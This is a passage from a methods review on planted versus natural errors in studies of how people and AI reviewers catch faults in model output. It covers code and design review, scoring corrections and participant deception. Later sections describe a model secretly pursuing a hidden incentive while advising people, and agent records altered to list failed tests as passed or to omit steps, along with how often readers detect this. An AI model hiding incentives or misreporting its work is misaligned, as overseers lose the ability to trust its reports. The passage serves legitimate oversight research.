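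The 2024 experiment at OpenAI is an early comparison of planted and natural bugs in code written by a language model. Contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to insert subtle bugs, and were asked to check that an AI reviewer missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The natural bugs were ones that ChatGPT had made and a person had already caught. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average, which is unsurprising because they were selected to be hard to find, while the natural bugs were selected from those people had found.

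Most newer comparisons have the opposite result. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 language models judge code for computer hardware. Each of 42 designs had one version with a bug that a language model had made while writing the code and another with a single planted change, such as a swapped operator. A simulation identified the faulty code, so the unplanted bugs could include some that no reader would have noticed.

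Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error in correct database answers and counted how often automatic checks made the system withhold the answer. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) planted nine defects in each of 47 design documents and tested 11 older documents with a defect that developers had later corrected.

| What was tested | Planted defects | Natural defects |
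|---|---|---|
| Bugs in hardware code that AI reviewers missed | 1.8% (9 of 504) | 5.6% (28 of 504) |
| Wrong database answers that the system withheld | 70% to 100%, depending on the error | 43.7% |
| Defects in software designs that one AI reviewer found | 88.4% of those visible in the document | 4 of 11 |

The database result is worse than it looks because the system also withheld 35.7% of its correct answers. It was only eight percentage points more likely to withhold a natural error than a correct answer. Among the planted errors, it withheld every answer with an invented table or a wrong number. Its lowest rate was 70%, for answers that left out part of the question, which are the closest in the set to an omission defect.

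The 11 older design documents are a very small sample, and their defects may be unusually hard to find, since they remained in the documents until somebody corrected them later. The OpenAI experiment had the opposite selection, because a person had already caught every natural bug in it.

The hardware figures differ by less than four percentage points, but that is enough to make an error-seeding estimate misleading. If a program had 1,000 natural bugs, these reviewers would find 944. The formula would give a total of 962, leaving about 18 bugs to find, when the true number was 56.

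Similar gaps appear in other fields. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checking, GPT-5.1 detected 66% of faulty citations generated by language models and 85% of those made by altering an entry. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that F1 scores for AI code review fell by 92% when only real samples were used. It attributes the drop to the planted bugs being confined to a few lines, following familiar patterns and appearing one at a time.

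Some evidence suggests that planted errors can be a good guide to genuine ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector trained only on errors planted in scientific peer reviews. The detector found all 20 of the genuine errors that people had identified in 1,161 real reviews, but its false-alarm rate was 22.1%. With only 20 errors, the true detection rate could be as low as 83%. The small number of errors in more than a thousand reviews also shows again how rare genuine errors are.

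The detection rate depends partly on which defects the experimenter plants. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every system found more of the planted errors as the errors became more blatant. In *FLAWS* (2025), errors that GPT-5 had inserted into scientific papers were generally harder to identify than those inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Planting subtle omissions and blatant false statements would make omissions seem harder to detect, even if the two were equally hard to detect in general.

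Expert review is not a reliable way to check whether planted errors are realistic. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 generated programs for students' work and rated the generated errors as more plausible than real ones, at 4.27 against 3.78 on average. The generated errors looked like textbook mistakes and were less messy than the real ones. Readers may find a clean, single mistake convincing because it is easy to recognize, but that would also make it easier to catch.

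A compromise is to make natural errors more frequent. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of benchmarks for false model output, calls an error "semi-natural" when the model makes it unprompted but under conditions chosen to produce errors. In the warfarin case, a researcher could give the model an incomplete medication list and keep the drafts that lack the warning. The researcher wouldn't control the wording, but the model would have made the omission itself. Another option is to test natural errors alongside the planted ones. *OptArgus* (2026) does this for mathematical optimization, with 6,292 outputs from 13 models. A study with human reviewers could use far fewer, and a small set would reveal only a large difference in detection between planted and natural errors.

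### Using a live model as the aid

Unlike a script, a live model can answer participants' follow-up questions, but the experimenter loses some control.

One difficulty is that a model's output varies between runs. Farrag removed 141 decisions from a set of documents and gave the documents to an AI reviewer three times. The reviewer caught 79 of the missing decisions every time, 19 in some runs but not others, and 43 never. A developer relying on this reviewer could make an omission error on one of those 19 only in a session where the reviewer missed it. Simple verdicts may be steadier. When Mahmud asked three models for five verdicts on each piece of hardware code, all five agreed on 93% to 94% of the items.

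The software around a model can also change during a study. Farrag compared a single AI reviewer with a plugin that runs a review in five stages. The plugin's detection rate was 1.9 percentage points higher than the single reviewer's on the first 12 documents and 11.1 points lower on the other 35. The program that ran the reviews had changed version between the two sets of documents, and the study can't establish whether that caused the difference. Venkat and Anjali lost the test program and the edited prompt from their first experiment and had to rebuild both within two weeks.

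A provider could also withdraw the model altogether. These studies don't report this problem, but a hospital trial that recruits for a year could easily outlast the model it is testing. Saved replies would let other researchers repeat the analysis, but not hold the same kind of conversation with new participants.

A live model told to make mistakes may not make them as instructed. Jones and colleagues instructed their assistant to argue for wrong answers, and some of these positions were hard to maintain coherently. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that conflict with models' training, includes a task to misspell six listed adjectives. One sample answer misspells "reclusive" but spells "precious" correctly. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which needed a large set of false answers, used a prompt that banned disclaimers, corrections and any mention of the instructions. The ban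 shows that the researchers anticipated such disclosures, but not how often they happen. A model might also refuse outright, especially if the requested error is a dangerous dose, though this is an inference and not a finding of these studies.

Omission defects are probably even harder to maintain in conversation. Suppose researchers instruct a model to leave out the warfarin warning, and the doctor asks whether metronidazole interacts with any of the patient's medicines. A truthful answer removes the defect, while a false "no" turns it into a commission defect. The researchers would have to read each conversation to know which error the doctor could have made, and more careful doctors, who ask more questions, would have fewer opportunities to make an omission error.

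Participants can also consult a second model. Jones and colleagues told people not to use outside sources, and excluded one of the 140 they recruited, who admitted using them. Others may have used them without saying so. Consulting a second model contaminates a study of unaided judgement, but at work it would be a sensible way to check an answer, so a study of everyday reliance would do better to record such checks than to forbid them.

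### Errors that nobody planted

A researcher who plants a defect knows of one fault, but the rest of the text may contain others, as the clinicians' reference notes did. Even the planted fault may not be real, and when reviewers catch nearly every real defect, a few wrong labels can account for most of the apparent errors. Mahmud began with 120 pairs of hardware designs and found that in six of them the "buggy" version worked as well as the correct one and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. These six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that the AI reviewers had seemed to miss. Most models had seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one source, and all of those misses came from three mislabelled pairs.

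The reference answers can be wrong too. Venkat and Anjali used a language model to grade database answers, and it judged 161 of the 1,534 reference answers in their first experiment to be wrong. When they rebuilt the grader and ran it again on the same output, the share of answers graded correct rose from 72.9% to 82.6%, which cut the apparent error rate by more than a third.

One expert's approval is weak evidence that the version without a planted defect is free of defects. McAleese and colleagues took ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless" and kept those in which an AI reviewer reported a problem. Contractors who saw the AI's comments agreed in 24% of cases that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without such comments, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The comments may have led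 some contractors to see faults that weren't there, but they probably also drew attention to real faults that people overlook.

Sometimes the right answer depends on knowledge that few people have. Venkat and Anjali give an illustrative example of a query that counts the sites in one state that hold a chemical. The query returns 2 instead of the true answer, 213, because the organization stopped filling in the location column years ago. An outside expert would find the query valid and the count correct.

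Unplanted faults also complicate the scoring. In Farrag's study, a single AI reviewer reported about 23 findings per document, and about 18 of them matched no planted defect. Some may have been false alarms and others real problems that nobody had listed. If reviewers only accept or reject a draft, the researcher can't tell which fault they noticed. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model in Mahmud's study, rejected 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them. Reviewers therefore need to state what is wrong, and somebody has to decide whether it matches the planted defect.

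### Sham defects and the scoring correction

Scorers have to judge whether a participant found the planted defect, and they can wrongly give or withhold credit. If a doctor writes "please check the safety of this", one scorer might credit her with finding the missing warfarin warning and another might not. Farrag measured both kinds of mistake in his scorers, which were three language models.

To measure undeserved credit, Farrag added six sham defects per document, descriptions of defects that nobody had planted. The scorers received them mixed with the real ones, without labels to tell them apart. A sham defect tests whether the scorer credits a match that isn't there, while a clean twin tests the reviewer. The scorers wrongly credited 26 of 2,256 sham defects, or 1.15%. To measure missed credit, Farrag had another model write findings that did describe the planted defects. The scorers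 recognized 3,362 of these 3,384 findings, or 99.35%.

The two rates allow a correction. Let r be the share of planted defects that reviewers really found, s the share of true findings that scorers recognize, and f the share of shams that they credit. The observed detection rate p then has two parts, real finds that the scorers recognized and misses that they credited by mistake:

p = r × s + (1 − r) × f

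Solving for r gives:

r = (p − f) ÷ (s − f)

With Farrag's overall rates, an observed 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.0115) ÷ (0.9935 − 0.0115), or 39.6%. The correction hardly matters with scorers this accurate, but with less accurate ones it can change a comparison between omission and commission defects. If scorers recognize 85% of true findings and credit 8% of shams, apparent catch rates of 40% for commission defects and 10% for omission defects become 41.6% and 2.6%, so the gap grows from 30 points to 39.

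Longer reviews give scorers more chances to find a spurious match, so a single correction for the whole study could mislead. In Farrag's study, the scorers credited 11 of 282 shams when they read the plugin's final reports, and 24 when they also read its earlier-stage reports. He therefore calculated the rates separately for each kind of reviewer and defect.

The correction also assumes that scorers are as accurate on reviewers' own findings as on the prepared ones. They probably aren't, because a finding written to describe a defect will usually be clearer than a hurried comment. If they are less accurate on reviewers' findings, s is too high and the corrected rate too low. Crediting a sham can also be correct, because a reviewer may really have made that false complaint. Farrag had no independent human labels to test the scoring. When his earlier and later scoring instructions gave different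 results on 114 matches, he asked two more models to decide, and their decisions differed on 81.

### Deceiving the participants

These studies usually have to hide which outputs are faulty, and sometimes that they contain planted faults at all. Jones and colleagues' consent form told participants that the study involved some deception, which the researchers would explain fully at the end. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), in which a model secretly pursued an incentive while giving advice, had ethics board approval and avoided extreme or illegal harms. Afterward, the researchers told participants about the hidden incentive and let them ask questions.

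This openness may affect the result, because people who expect a trick are likely to check more carefully than they would at work. Skitka and Lyell and colleagues accepted a similar risk when they warned participants that the aid could fail. Such a warning is honest without revealing where the faults are, and a responsible employer would tell staff the same about a language model.

The debriefing can also provide data. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people rated an agent's advice, learned about its hidden incentive and then rated the same advice again. A researcher studying drafted replies could show doctors the planted defects afterward and ask whether they had noticed each one. The researcher would need to interpret the answers carefully, because the pilots readily remembered signs of a fire that never happened.

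In medicine, the debriefing has to explain each planted defect. A doctor who believed a false dose needs the correct one, and a doctor who accepted a draft without the warfarin warning may not realize that anything was missing unless the researcher names the omission. Debriefed doctors may also tell colleagues who haven't taken part yet, which is a concern when a study needs 141 reviewers per defect type from a small profession. Planting the same defects in live messages to patients would require someone to intercept every faulty reply before it was sent, and a doctor who knew about that safeguard might check less.

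### When the defect is in an agent's record

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to produce a result, such as a change to a program, and the person who approves the result often relies on a record of those steps. The defect may then be in the record instead of the work. A record that lists a failed test as passed has a commission defect, and one that leaves the test out has an omission defect, though the finished program may be the same in both cases.

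In *HEARSAY*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers notice such defects. They had software agents carry out 14 programming tasks, then removed, changed or added one item in copies of 115 records. Before using the altered copies, they made sure that a strong model couldn't pick them out better than chance when shown each one beside its original. This took five rounds of repairs, so the results apply to careful alterations. Three language models and a human panel then judged the records one at a time. The panel's verdict on each record was the majority vote of three readers.

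| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

In a smaller test, the researchers made the software that runs an agent omit one of the agent's replies from 14 records and add an invented sentence to 14 others. When asked directly whether each record was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 with an omission, all 14 with a fabrication and 5 of 13 honest ones. It could apparently recognize the invented sentences but not the missing replies. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 8 of the 14 with an omission, 11 of the 14 with a fabrication and 11 of 14 honest ones, so it did no better on fabrications than on honest records.

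Records from real software already have omissions that nobody planted. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, rejects a reply in which the model requests several actions at once, and it records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked actions that the model had requested. An experimenter who used such records as matched controls without defects would count a reader's justified suspicion as a false alarm.

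Dai and colleagues found these gaps because they kept a second log outside the software that writes the record. A program that compared the two logs flagged 64 of 66 alterations and none of 84 unaltered records. Just giving a language model the second log along with the record didn't help it identify the fault the agent had been working on. A person would probably also need the differences pointed out, since comparing two long logs by eye is slow.

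A second source also helped in Farrag's study. An AI reviewer that saw only the design document detected 62.4% of the decisions missing from it. When it also had the conversation in which the developer had agreed on those decisions, it detected 94.8%. The conversation made almost no difference to how often it detected defects that were visible in the document itself.

In a study of automation bias, a manager who has only the agent's record cannot make a commission error, because she has no contradicting evidence to disregard. The experimenter has to give her access to an outside log or the test itself, and record whether she opens it.
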